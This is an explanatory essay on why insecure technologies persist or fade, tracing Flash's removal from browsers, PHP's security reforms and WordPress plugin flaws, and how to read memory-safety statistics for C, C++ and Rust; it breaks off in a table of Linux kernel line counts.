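A website can check which plug-ins a browser has. Under LaForge's proposal, Chrome would leave Flash off the list. A site with an HTML5 version would then serve that version, and the visitor would notice nothing. If the site still tried to run Flash, or linked to Adobe's download page, Chrome would prompt the visitor to choose whether to allow Flash.

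Google gradually increased the number of sites on which Chrome asked for permission to run Flash, using a score of up to 100 for how much each person used each site. In January 2017, Chrome asked only on sites with a score below 1, which the person hardly ever visited and had the least reason to allow. The threshold rose in steps and reached 100 in October, when every site with Flash needed permission. From September 2018, Chrome discarded the answer whenever the user restarted the browser, and from July 2019, users had to find Flash in the settings and switch it on before Chrome would ask.

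Anyone determined to use Flash could still do so at each of these stages. But site owners had to assume that many visitors would not bother, which gave them a strong reason to replace it. Some owners resented the pressure. In a reply to LaForge's proposal, a developer from a successful games company passed on a remark from a Flash programmers' group that the technology was "not dying but being buried alive". The developer wrote that the company's users were very happy with Flash and that rewriting its huge codebase would be a heavy burden.

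Such companies had no major browser to recommend instead. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that Firefox would let users choose which sites could run Flash from August 2017 and would disable it for most users in 2019. Microsoft had a similar plan. Apple's Safari already kept Flash off unless the user approved it for each site, according to WebKit's *Adobe Announces Flash Distribution and Updates to End*.

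Adobe had little financial reason to fight for Flash. A vice president told Vanian that the company did not expect ending Flash to affect its finances, and Adobe also sold Animate, a design tool that could produce HTML5 content. NDTV reported that Adobe even built the final block into Flash Player well in advance, so people could not avoid it by refusing the last update.

### A plug-in is easier to remove than a language

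Flash Player was a separate program that the browser started when a page needed it, so browser makers could disable it and the rest of the page would still work. They have no such control over PHP, which runs on a website's own server. C and C++ are even harder to remove this way, because developers convert the code into machine instructions before users receive it. Chrome itself is written largely in C++ and could not run without it.

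Ownership matters too. One company supplied Flash Player and could discontinue it, whereas several organizations make C and C++ compilers, the programs that convert source code into machine code. Even if all of those organizations stopped making them, existing programs would keep working.

Java shows the difference within a single technology. Many companies use Java on their servers, but it also had a browser plug-in that let web pages run Java programs. For a time, attackers targeted this plug-in more than Flash. Solutionary's top ten flaws for exploit kits in 2013 included eight in Java and one in Flash.

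Browser makers got rid of the Java plug-in without changing the language itself. According to Kinlan's summary of their plans, Safari would behave as if Java were not installed unless the user enabled it. Firefox would drop its old plug-in system in 2017 and keep only Flash, which users would have to click to activate. On that schedule, Java left Firefox about four years after its worst year in the exploit-kit rankings, while Flash lasted five and a half years after the Hacking Team leak. Flash probably lasted longer because far more websites depended on it.

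The Java episode also suggests that attackers move to another target when one becomes harder to exploit. As new Java flaws became scarcer after 2013, exploit kit developers turned to Flash. By 2017, when Flash was fading, seven of Recorded Future's top ten flaws were in Microsoft products. Removing a plug-in ends the attacks on it, but the total number of attacks may fall by less.

### Ten years and eight months

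Adobe blocked Flash content ten years and eight months after Jobs's letter, and almost three and a half years after announcing the end. Most users were out of danger sooner, because by early 2018, almost eight years after the letter, the share of desktop Chrome users who encountered Flash on a given day had fallen by nine tenths. This was too late to prevent much of the harm, because attacks on Flash were at or near their peak in 2015, when the plug-in had been notorious for at least five years and was still on most desktop computers. RadicalNotion.AI's *Adobe Flash Player Vulnerabilities* counts 36 Flash flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

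Some people kept Flash after official support ended. In October 2020 Microsoft released an update that removed Flash from Windows and could not be uninstalled, but Ducklin noted that the update removed only the copy that Windows controlled. Companies with old internal software could buy continued support from the firm Harman. Until September 2021, they could also use an administrator setting to keep Flash running in older versions of Chrome.

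Nobody seems to know how many working copies of Flash remained, but researchers have counted the websites that used it. *A Longitudinal Study of Vulnerable Client-side Resources and Web Developers’ Updating Behaviors* (Lim, Kwon and Kim, 2023) checked the home pages of the million most popular sites every week for four years. It found Flash on 9,880 of them in early 2018, 4,218 in December 2020 and 3,195 in February 2022. The number fell by about 26% a year before support ended and 21% a year afterwards, so the end of support did not speed up removal. Most of the remaining Flash files were harmless to visitors because their browsers could no longer play them.

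The main exception was in China. In May 2023, Lim and colleagues tested ten leading desktop browsers and found that only one, the Mac version of 360 Extreme Browser, still supported Flash. The browser, made by the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, used a Chrome version from November 2019. It sent users who opened a page with Flash to flash.cn, which offered a customized version of the old player.

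The owners who kept Flash longest also seem to have been less careful than those who left. A site can let a Flash file control the web page around it, even if the file comes from another site, which is dangerous because an attacker may have made it. Over the four years, the share of Flash sites that gave this permission to files from other sites rose from 21% to 30%.

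## Why does PHP still run most websites?

Browser makers could not disable PHP as they had disabled Flash, because PHP runs on the website's server. A PHP program typically fetches text from a database, assembles a page and sends the browser only the result. Anyone who wanted websites to stop using PHP had to persuade their owners, and by the mid-2000s critics could cite many security problems.

### Variables that a visitor could set

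PHP was popular because beginners could get a website working quickly, and some of its worst hazards came from features meant to help them. Edge (2006), in *The state of PHP security*, called register_globals the worst offender. When this setting was on, PHP turned every value in a web request into a variable in the program. An address ending in `?color=red` gave the program a variable called `$color` with the value "red", and the programmer didn't have to do anything. But visitors could also create variables that the programmer never meant them to touch:

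```php
if (password_is_correct()) {
    $admin = true;
}
if ($admin) {
    show_customer_records();
}
```

The programmer assumes that `$admin` is empty unless the password was correct. With register_globals on, a visitor who adds `?admin=1` to the address sets `$admin` before the first line runs, and sees the records without a password. Setting `$admin = false` at the start of the program would prevent this, but PHP did not require it and many programmers left it out.

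PHP's developers turned register_globals off by default in 2002. Edge found that many hosting companies still had it on four years later because their customers demanded it, and that PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, seemed to think it should have stayed on by default. For convenience, PHP also let the `include` command, which loads a file of code, accept a web address, so attackers could trick a carelessly written program into loading and running their own code from another server.

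### Queries built from raw input

SQL injection can happen in any language, but PHP programmers were especially likely to learn the dangerous way of writing a database query. A login page might contain this:

```php
$db->query("SELECT id FROM users
            WHERE name = '$name' AND password = '$password'");
```

Suppose that a visitor types `' OR 1=1 -- ` as the name. The database receives:

```sql
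SELECT id FROM users
WHERE name = '' OR 1=1 -- ' AND password = '...'
```

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early. The condition `1=1` is always true, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line, including the password check, into a comment, so the database returns every user. A program that takes the first one logs the attacker in as that user, who is often the administrator, according to thePHP.cc's *Why Magic Quotes are gone in PHP 7*.

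The safe form sends the query and the visitor's data to the database separately:

```php
$q = $db->prepare("SELECT id FROM users
                   WHERE name = ? AND password = ?");
$q->execute([$name, $password]);
```

Now the database looks for a user whose name is literally `' OR 1=1 -- ` and finds nobody. The language's manual recommends this method in PHP's *SQL Injection*, but warns that the placeholders work only for data. If visitors can choose how to sort a list, for example, the program must check their choice against a list of allowed values. (A real site should also store passwords only in scrambled form.)

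PHP already offered placeholders in 2006, but Edge had trouble finding information about them. One of Google's top ten results for "php tutorial" taught the vulnerable method instead.

PHP's developers had tried to solve the problem automatically with a feature called magic quotes, which put a backslash before every quotation mark in incoming data. The backslash makes the database treat the mark as ordinary text, which defeats the attack above. It doesn't help when a query expects a number, because the attacker then needs no quotation mark. Administrators could also turn magic quotes off, so a program that was safe on one server might be vulnerable on another. If a programmer also added backslashes by hand, the data could end up with two sets. thePHP.cc, a consulting company, thought the basic mistake was to alter the data before knowing where it would go, because the characters dangerous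 in a database query differ from those dangerous in a web page.

### The Month of PHP Bugs

In December 2006 the researcher Stefan Esser resigned from PHP's security team. "Any attempt to improve the security of PHP from the inside is futile," he wrote, as quoted in ITPro Today's *A Month of PHP Bugs* (2007). In March 2007 he published flaws in PHP itself, not in programs written in it. *Month of PHP bugs gets rolling* (Broersma, 2007) reported 11 in the first five days, including one that PHP's developers had fixed and then reintroduced. The numbered list eventually passed 40.

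Esser had said beforehand that most of the bugs would be buffer overflows and similar memory errors. The software that runs PHP programs is written in C, so a website could have a memory-safety flaw even if its owner had never written any C.

Esser acknowledged that the Month of PHP Bugs did not expose the main cause of break-ins. In The Register's interview *PHP security from the inside* (2007), he said he was quite sure that attackers broke into most servers through flaws in PHP applications, which were usually much easier to exploit than flaws in PHP itself. He thought it unfair to blame PHP for SQL injection, but he blamed it for register_globals and for attacks that loaded code from another server.

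PHP's developers responded to Esser's numbered reports and credited several of them in the release notes for version 4.4.7. Later that year one of the developers, Alshanetsky, conceded in *State of PHP Security* (2007) that the project had been reactive about security and had designed PHP with features in mind. But when a follow-up project reported more than 60 bugs in 2010, the chief executive of the PHP company Zend replied that programmers could avoid most of them with proper coding, according to *'Month of PHP Security' Finds 60 Bugs* (darthcamaro).

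### From 80.6% of sites to 70.5%

W3Techs takes the websites whose server-side language it can identify and calculates the share that use PHP. A small bakery's site counts as much as Wikipedia. One site can also use several languages, according to the note in W3Techs' *Usage of server-side programming languages for websites* (2020), so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. These are the figures for five of the languages and frameworks in W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of server-side programming languages* (2026):

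| Date | PHP | ASP.NET | JavaScript | Ruby | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 80.6% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| January 2020 | 78.9% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| January 2023 | 77.7% | 7.4% | 2.3% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| January 2026 | 72.4% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| August 23, 2026 | 70.2% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 5.4% |

On August 4, 2026, W3Techs put PHP's share at 70.5%. That share fell by only about three percentage points in the eight years to January 2023, but has since fallen by about two a year. Security seems an unlikely reason for the faster decline, which began a decade after PHP's developers had removed its most notorious features. ASP.NET's decline is even harder to reconcile with the idea that reputation drives migration. ASP.NET, the part of Microsoft's .NET used for websites, has lost three quarters of its share since 2015, even though .NET was one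 of the two safer alternatives that eWeek's editors recommended in 2002.

PHP is less common on busy sites. In June 2026 it ran on 71.1% of all sites with a known language but 57.3% of those in the top 1,000, according to W3Techs' *Usage of server-side programming languages broken down by ranking* (2026). JavaScript was more common on busy sites, running on 30.5% of the top 1,000 compared with 6.4% of all sites. A security reputation should matter most at large companies, because they employ programmers who choose a language deliberately. But these companies also care about speed and the supply of programmers, and more than half of the biggest sites still use PHP for something.

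### Most owners chose WordPress, not PHP

WordPress is a free program, written in PHP, for running a website without writing code. It ran 41.1% of all websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of WordPress* (2026). PHP sites make up at most 70.5% of all websites, so at least 58% of PHP sites run WordPress. A restaurant owner who installs WordPress to publish menus may never learn that it uses PHP.

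WordPress had security problems too, from early on. CERIAS (2007), a security research center at Purdue University, counted seven new vulnerabilities in it in March 2007. Esser thought it was badly designed because it altered all incoming data at the start and later put variables straight into its queries. Yet WordPress's share of all websites rose from 13.1% in 2011 to 43.1% in 2023, according to the W3Techs figures in HostAdvice's *WordPress Statistics for 2026*. This growth probably explains much of PHP's stability in those years.

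Owners who want to leave WordPress have to give up their plugins. These add-ons, mostly from other developers, provide features such as contact forms and online shops. WooCommerce, a shop plugin, is on 19.8% of WordPress sites. Its users would have to move their product, customer and order records to new shop software.

PHP also suits cheap hosting. A hosting company can put hundreds of small sites on one machine because a PHP program normally runs only while it is building a page. Customers can install a PHP program by copying its files to the server. Hosts support PHP because their customers want WordPress, and WordPress's developers try to keep it working on as many hosts as possible.

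Some site owners who leave PHP probably aren't choosing a language either. Much of Ruby's growth since 2015 likely comes from Shopify, a service built largely in Ruby that runs online shops for a monthly fee. Shopify's staff patch its software, so moving there may well make a shop safer, even if the owner moved for the payment system.

### Repairs that took a decade

PHP's developers mostly agreed that magic quotes had to go, but they were afraid of breaking existing websites. *Magical Quotes in PHP* (Olson, 2008) proposed discouraging the feature at once and removing it in PHP 6. The other developers accepted the plan, but they later abandoned PHP 6. *Magic Quotes in PHP, the Finalé* (Convissor, 2011) pointed out that magic quotes were still on by default. The settings file that came with PHP turned them off, but administrators without that file got them and saw no warning.

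PHP's developers removed magic quotes and register_globals in PHP 5.4, released in 2012, ten years after they had turned register_globals off by default. They had some reason to be cautious, since a program that relied on the backslashes that magic quotes added would become open to SQL injection without them.

PHP 7, released in 2015, removed the old MySQL interface, which had no placeholders. PHP's *Original MySQL API* directs programmers to two newer interfaces, both of which support the safe form of query. PHP 7 was also much faster than PHP 5, which gave owners a reason to upgrade unrelated to security. PHP 8 warns more prominently when a program uses a variable it never set, the habit that made register_globals so dangerous.

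Sites benefit from these changes only after someone upgrades them. The dates below come from PHP's *Unsupported Branches* and PHP's *Supported Versions* (2026):

| PHP version | Share of PHP sites, August 2026 | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.5% | Only for 8.2 to 8.5; ended for 8.0 in November 2023 and for 8.1 in December 2025 |
| 7 | 29.4% | Ended in November 2022 |
| 5 | 8.0% | Ended in December 2018 |
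| 4 | 0.1% | Ended in August 2008 |

At least 37.5% of PHP sites were therefore running a version past end of life. The true figure was higher because some version 8 sites ran 8.0 or 8.1, which no longer got fixes either. Figures in 20i's *WordPress to Drop Support for PHP 7.2 and 7.3*, from early 2026, imply that almost exactly half of WordPress installations ran a version of PHP that no longer got fixes. Another 27% ran 8.2, whose fixes end on December 31, 2026. Some Linux distributors and hosting companies write their own fixes for old versions, so some of these sites are still protected.

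WordPress could push websites off old versions of PHP by refusing to run on them, but it usually waits until nearly everyone has stopped using them. Its rule of thumb is to drop a version once fewer than 5% of installations use it. It stopped supporting PHP 5 in August 2023, more than four years after the last fixes (WordPress' *Dropping support for PHP 5* (2023)). WordPress 7.0 (2026) requires at least PHP 7.4, which had by then gone more than three years without fixes (WordPress' *Dropping support for PHP 7.2 and 7.3* (2026)).

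### Flaws in plugins

Most security flaws now reported in WordPress sites are in plugins. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counted 11,334 new flaws in 2025, 42% more than in 2024. Plugins had 91% of them, and themes, which control a site's appearance, had 9%. The WordPress core, the program without additions, had six, all of low priority. For 46% of the flaws, the developer had no fix ready when the details became public.

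Patchstack sells protection against such flaws, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, yet it judged that only 36% of them were an actual threat. But it saw attacks on about half of the high-impact flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. Six of the ten flaws that attackers targeted most in 2025 dated from earlier years, which implies that many owners still hadn't updated. The *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Wordfence, another security company, put the number of infected sites at 474,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

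WordPress's core also had a serious flaw in July 2026. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes how an attacker could combine an SQL injection with a second bug to take over a site without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that a researcher found the combination with an OpenAI model. Versions before 6.8 were not affected, so the SQL injection was in recent code, written almost twenty years after Esser complained about how WordPress built its queries.

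WordPress released the fix on July 17 and forced affected sites to install it automatically. Wordfence saw the first attempted attacks that evening. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* warned that the update could not help owners whose sites attackers had already entered. Still, the update reached ordinary owners far faster than any campaign to make them leave WordPress could have. Plugins are harder to fix this way because thousands of separate developers have to write the patches. *Protect The Shire* (2026) announced WordPress's goal of securing all 78,000 plugins and themes in its directory with help from AI.

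Plugins also account for many of the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of such vulnerabilities, including many that are not on CISA's list. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and that a third of them were in content management systems such as WordPress. This share was larger than in the past, and WordPress plugins accounted for much of it.

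Part of the increase comes from better record-keeping. Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan began assigning far more CVE numbers to plugin flaws around 2024, and Garrity links the later growth in exploited flaws to this change. Patchstack was also the first to report attacks on 70 of the 495, more than any other source. Few other kinds of software have several companies watching them so closely. The category also includes some software not written in PHP, such as Ghost (JavaScript) and Kentico (.NET).

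### Who reacted to PHP's reputation?

WordPress more than tripled its share of the web in the years after the Month of PHP Bugs, and PHP's own share hardly changed until 2023. The simplest interpretation is that PHP's bad security reputation did not drive websites away. However, W3Techs' yearly table starts in January 2015, almost three years after PHP's developers removed register_globals and magic quotes, so we cannot use it to determine whether the more dangerous PHP of 2006 would have kept its users.

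PHP's reputation for poor security may have pushed its developers into reforms that made leaving the language less necessary, but it was at most one influence among several. Although they fixed many of the bugs that Esser publicized, they had already turned register_globals off by default five years before his campaign and did not remove the feature until five years after it.

It is even less likely that reform kept people from leaving. Site owners would have had to consider moving because of PHP's security and then decide that it had improved enough. Most of them had picked WordPress rather than PHP, and about half of WordPress installations were on versions of PHP without security fixes, which suggests that many owners weren't following its progress. They would probably have stayed even if PHP hadn't been reformed, and attackers would have broken into more of their sites. Reform was valuable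 because it protected people who were never going to move.

Changes to PHP can do little about the plugin flaws that attackers now exploit most. Patchstack ranks broken access control first among these flaws. It occurs when a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to perform an action. A programmer can forget that check just as easily in Java or Rust.

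## What share of security flaws are memory errors?

The security case for leaving C and C++ is stronger than the case for leaving PHP. People who make it usually cite one statistic, that about 70% of serious security flaws are memory-safety flaws. That figure comes from a few large products written mostly in C and C++ and is several years old.

### Where the 70% comes from

Microsoft popularized the figure in *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), which drew on a conference talk that Matt Miller had given earlier that year. It reported that memory-safety errors made up about 70% of the flaws, of any severity, that Microsoft fixed and assigned a CVE each year. A second Microsoft post, *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019), added that the proportion had hardly changed in over a decade, despite code review, training and automatic code checkers.

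One of the post's examples shows how a careful programmer can still make such an error. A function in Microsoft's Edge browser correctly checked that a position in a piece of text was valid. It then called other code that could change the text's length, and afterwards copied data using the old position, which might no longer be valid.

Chrome's figure, from 2020, covers a narrower set of bugs. Chromium's *Memory safety* analyzed 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015, all of which affected the stable version that ordinary users run. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs. Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) also gave a share of about 70% for high severity flaws in Android. In Google's later figures, which count the critical and high severity flaws in Android's security bulletins, the share for 2019 was 76%.

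| Product | Years | Flaws counted | Memory-safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's products | Each year to 2019 | All that Microsoft fixed and gave a CVE | About 70% |
| Chrome | 2015 to 2020 | 912 high or critical bugs in the stable version | About 70% |
| Android | 2019 | Critical and high severity flaws in bulletins | 76% |
| Android | 2025 | Flaws in the Android platform | Below 20% |

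The first three rows give historical figures. The last comes from Vander Stoep, who reported in November 2025 that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's security flaws for the first time.

Many others repeated the 70% figure, some without its limits. CISA quoted both Microsoft and Chrome when it urged software executives to adopt memory-safe languages. Google (2022) wrote that memory errors had made up more than 65% of vulnerabilities "across products, and across the industry". That cannot be right for the whole industry, which includes WordPress plugins. Google (2024) was more careful and applied the 70% figure only to severe flaws in "memory-unsafe codebases".

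Published figures vary a good deal even for one product. Miller's slides for a later talk, Microsoft (2020), put the share at about 90% for Android and 60% for Chrome's high severity flaws. Android's *Memory safety*, a documentation page last updated in July 2025, still gives "over 60%" of high severity flaws, although Google had by then reported a far lower share for Android's bulletins.

### When the share falls but the number doesn't

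Suppose a product has 100 known flaws one year, 70 of them memory errors. The next year it again has 70 memory errors, but the number of other known flaws rises from 30 to 105 because a new team has started looking for them. The share that are memory errors falls from 70% to 40%, even though users are no safer from memory errors.

About half of the drop in memory-safety flaws' share of Android flaws between 2019 and 2022 came from growth in other flaws. According to Google, Android's bulletins listed 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, when they made up 36% of the total. These figures imply that other flaws roughly doubled, from about 70 to about 150. If they had stayed at 70, the share in 2022 would have been 55%. In 2023 the share kept falling even though the number of memory-safety flaws rose slightly, according to a footnote in Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities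 at the Source* (2024).

But the number of memory-safety flaws fell over the whole period. Google expected 36 in 2024, which would be 84% fewer than in 2019 and 24% of all flaws in 2024. Google attributes the drop mainly to writing new code in safer languages. The number is better evidence of progress than the share because it doesn't depend on how many other flaws people report.

Memory errors can become a bigger problem even when their share of security flaws stays steady. The yearly counts in Microsoft's slides add up to about 89 memory errors among 128 flaws in 2006 (70%) and 454 among 670 in 2019 (68%), a fivefold increase in number. Some of that growth must reflect Microsoft's larger range of software and more people searching it for bugs.

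All these figures count only the flaws that someone found. Fuzzing is especially good at finding memory errors, because they often make a program crash. A project that starts fuzzing heavily may therefore report a higher share of memory errors even if its code has not changed.

Counting all flaws equally also ignores how dangerous each one is. In 2022, memory errors were 36% of the flaws in Android's bulletins, but 86% of those rated critical and 89% of those an attacker could exploit remotely. Google explains that a flaw in a permission check usually exposes one kind of information, often only to an app already on the phone. An attacker who uses a memory error to run code inside a program can reach everything that program can, and can use the program to attack others.

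### All flaws, exploited flaws and zero-days

Across all software, the share is much lower than 70%. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, classified the 40,323 CVEs published in 2026 up to late July and put memory corruption at 18% or 19%, depending on which of the article's two sets of figures is used. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the article does not explain its classification in detail and Verma works for Securin, a security company.

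MITRE's yearly ranking of software weaknesses makes a low share plausible. The top four weaknesses in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) are found mostly in websites. The first two are cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser, and SQL injection. The highest-ranked memory error, writing outside the intended area of memory, is fifth.

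The total number of CVEs changes quickly, so any share of it is unstable. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of cross-site scripting CVEs rose by more than 3,000 in a year. An increase like that lowers the memory-safety share even if C code gets no safer. The CVE Program published 17,004 CVEs in October 2026, four times as many as in January, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, so Verma's figures from July may already be out of date.

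Memory errors make up a similar share of the flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) covers 182 flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, from June 2024 to June 2025. The most common type, with 20 flaws, was command injection, in which an attacker tricks a program into passing text to the operating system as a command. The top ten in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) also included 14 use-after-free bugs, 12 out-of-bounds writes and 6 overflows of the heap, the area where programs keep data of varying size. Those 32 memory errors are about 18% of the 182 flaws. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because rarer kinds of memory error did not make the top ten and some records are too vague to classify.

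Memory errors are more common among zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, than among security flaws in general. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025 and that roughly 35% were memory errors.

| Flaws counted | Period | Memory-safety share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVEs | 2026, to July | 18–19% | Verma |
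| CVEs with a public exploit | 2026, to July | About 10% | Verma |
| Known exploited vulnerabilities | June 2024 to June 2025 | About 18% or more | MITRE |
| Zero-days | 2025 | Roughly 35% | Charrier and colleagues |

In 2024, Google had estimated from an internal analysis that 75% of the CVEs used in zero-day attacks were memory errors. Google did not give the years covered or the method, so the two figures do not establish that the share halved. But attackers' targets have changed in a way that would lower the share. By 2025, 48% of zero-days were in products for businesses, such as firewalls and remote-access systems, and fewer than 10% were in browsers. Charrier and colleagues found that command injection was common in business products, where it often lets attackers run code reliably without having to exploit a memory error, which is difficult. Use-after-free bugs remained a leading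 way into browsers and the cores of operating systems.

The low share of memory errors among public exploits fits this explanation. A working command injection may be one line of text, while an exploit for a memory error often has to defeat several layers of protection. Spies and surveillance companies can pay for that work, but most criminals don't need to. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports CISA's finding that most compromises in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws.

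The benefit of leaving C and C++ therefore depends heavily on who is at risk. A journalist whose phone a government wants to break into could benefit a great deal from a memory-safe phone, while a small firm with an outdated website would benefit much less. If every program had been memory-safe in 2025, about a third of that year's zero-days would not have existed. Attackers would probably have replaced some of them with other flaws, as exploit kit developers did when new Java flaws became scarce.

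### A thousand flaws per million lines, or 0.2

The 70% figure describes the kinds of flaw in a product, but it cannot show how many a different language would have prevented. The most striking evidence on that question is a comparison of vulnerability density, the number of security flaws per million lines of code. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, and that its Rust code has 0.2.

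The Rust figure of 0.2 flaws per million lines comes from the one potential memory-safety flaw that developers had found in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. At the density given for C and C++, the same amount of code would have contained 5,000 flaws. Vander Stoep cautiously describes this 5,000-to-1 ratio as "more than 1000x".

That one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for reading AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release, but gave it a CVE number so that the patch would get high priority. The flaw would have been hard to exploit on phones with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo puts forbidden areas around large blocks of memory, so a program that overflows one crashes before it can overwrite anything useful to an attacker. Google's crash reports did not clearly identify the overflow as the cause, which delayed the response.

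One event is very little to base a rate on. If the true density were 1.1 flaws per million lines, 5 million lines would contain 5.5 on average, but there would still be about a 2.7% chance of one or none. The data therefore cannot rule out a density five times higher than Vander Stoep's estimate. Even that density would be about 900 times lower than 1,000 per million lines.

The Rust code is also fairly new, and people may take years to find a flaw. Android had only about 1.5 million lines of Rust in late 2022, so most of the 5 million were less than three years old. Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. If that is because people find and fix flaws at a steady rate, they find 39% to 55% of them within two years. If the Rust code is two years old on average and its flaws are found equally fast, the 0.2 should be about 0.4 or 0.5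 once undiscovered flaws are included.

The larger problem is that the figure for C and C++, 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, is hard to reconcile with Android's security bulletins. These languages still made up most of Android's code in 2024, so there were almost certainly more than 5 million lines of them. At that density, they would have contained over 5,000 memory-safety flaws. Android's bulletins listed 223 in 2019, and at that rate listing 5,000 would take more than 22 years. So the figure must either include many flaws that never reached a bulletin or come from unusually bad parts of the system. Google's 2022 account supports the second explanation. It gave a density above one per thousand lines for "many" components and named media, Bluetooth and NFC, which all handle data from strangers.

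Google used some of the Rust code for storing cryptographic keys and for parts of the phone's networking, which attackers have good reason to target, so not all of it was used for easier tasks. But a fair test would compare Rust with C++ that the same programmers wrote in the same years for similar purposes. Vander Stoep compares code reviews and withdrawn changes in roughly this way, but he compares Rust's flaws with the historical record of C and C++.

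These weaknesses are too small to explain the whole gap between Rust and C and C++. Suppose that Android's C and C++ really average 100 flaws per million lines, a tenth of the published figure. Suppose also that Rust's density is 1.1, the highest plausible figure given the single event, and that it should be multiplied by 2.6 because the code is young. Rust would then have 2.9 flaws per million lines, about 35 times fewer than C and C++.

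### Four percent unsafe Rust

Rust programs can have memory errors mainly because the language lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe". Code in these blocks can do things that Rust's compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly or calling a function written in C. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, and the CrabbyAVIF flaw was in unsafe Rust.

Critics have suggested that unsafe Rust may be as dangerous as C, or worse. Android's figures are evidence against this. About 4% of its 5 million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines, are unsafe. At 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, that code would contain 200 flaws, and even at 100 per million it would contain 20, but developers had found one.

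Vander Stoep says Google doesn't know for certain why unsafe Rust does so well, but suggests some likely reasons. Contrary to common belief, an unsafe block keeps most of Rust's checks. Programmers keep these blocks small and separate, so a reviewer can judge one without understanding the whole program. Reviewers also give them more attention. In 2022, the Rust code for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, had only two uses of "unsafe". According to Google, the extra attention to them led reviewers to notice a possible error in the timing of two operations and guard against it.

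A team that used "unsafe" for half of its code, or did not review it carefully, should not expect Android's results.

### Do AI-found flaws lean towards memory errors?

If AI finds mostly memory errors, its discoveries will damage the reputation of C and C++ more than that of other languages. The only estimate of how AI's finds divide by type comes from Verma, who examined about 186 CVEs publicly credited to AI. Memory corruption made up 50.1% of them in one part of the article and 57.7% in another, both about three times its share of all CVEs. Injection flaws made up about 4%, compared with at least 20% of all CVEs.

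This finding is tentative because the percentages disagree and the sample is small. Garrity counted 1,061 flaws attributed to AI at about the same time, so Verma's sample may be unrepresentative. It also leaves out flaws whose finders used AI without mentioning it.

Even if AI finds do lean toward memory errors, the reason may be the choice of code. Verma's examples include flaws in the web server nginx and in the networking parts of Windows, which are written in C and C++. People found mostly memory errors in such software long before AI did. If 70% of the flaws in C and C++ products are memory errors, and almost none elsewhere are, AI tools would produce Verma's percentages without being especially good at finding memory errors, as long as 72% to 82% of the flaws they found were in C and C++ products.

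There is also good reason to expect the tools to find memory errors more readily than other flaws, because memory errors are easier to confirm. An AI system that suspects a buffer overflow can run the program with a suitable input and see whether it crashes. It can also use tools that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory, which give it a clear answer. A missing permission check causes no crash, so the AI has to work out who should be allowed to do what, and the code may not contain that information. Charrier and colleagues similarly argue that suppliers find it hard to detect logic and design flaws in business products because the software is behaving as designed.

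Separating the two explanations would require comparing the flaws that AI finds with those that people have found in the same programs. Verma compares AI's finds only with all CVEs and with CVEs that have public exploits, both of which come from a very different mix of software.

AI can find serious flaws that a memory-safe language would not have prevented. One example is the SQL injection in WordPress that a researcher found with an OpenAI model. Another is in ActiveMQ, a Java program that passes messages between other programs. VulnCheck reports that Naveen Sunkavally found this flaw with help from Anthropic's Claude, and that attackers have since exploited it.

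## How fast is software moving off C and C++?

In July 2002, eWeek's editors called for programmers to abandon insecure languages, with security-sensitive programs such as Apache and OpenSSH in mind. More than 24 years later, both are still written in C. Developers at a few large projects now write much of their new code in safer languages but have replaced very little of the old code.

Surveys of programmers show Rust growing without C or C++ shrinking. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share of respondents who used Rust rose from 5.1% in 2020 to 14.8% in 2025. C++ went from 23.9% to 23.5%, and C stayed at about 22%. These figures count people rather than code, so a programmer who tried Rust for a week may count as much as one who writes nothing else. Techzine reported in April 2026 that the head of the TIOBE index, which ranks languages by search-engine results, thought Rust's popularity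 was leveling off.

### Linux: 19 million lines of C and 89,000 of Rust

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, could use only C and assembly language until 2022, when they began accepting Rust as an experiment. A December 2025 patch, quoted by the Linux news site LWN, included the statement "the experiment is done, i.e. Rust is here to stay". Linux 7.0, released in April 2026, officially supports Rust.

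An LWN editor, daroc (2026), in *Lines by C vs Rust*, counted the lines in three successive versions, leaving out blank lines and comments:

| Linux version | Lines of C | Lines of Rust | Rust's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.17 | 18,951,316 | 23,163 | 0.12% |
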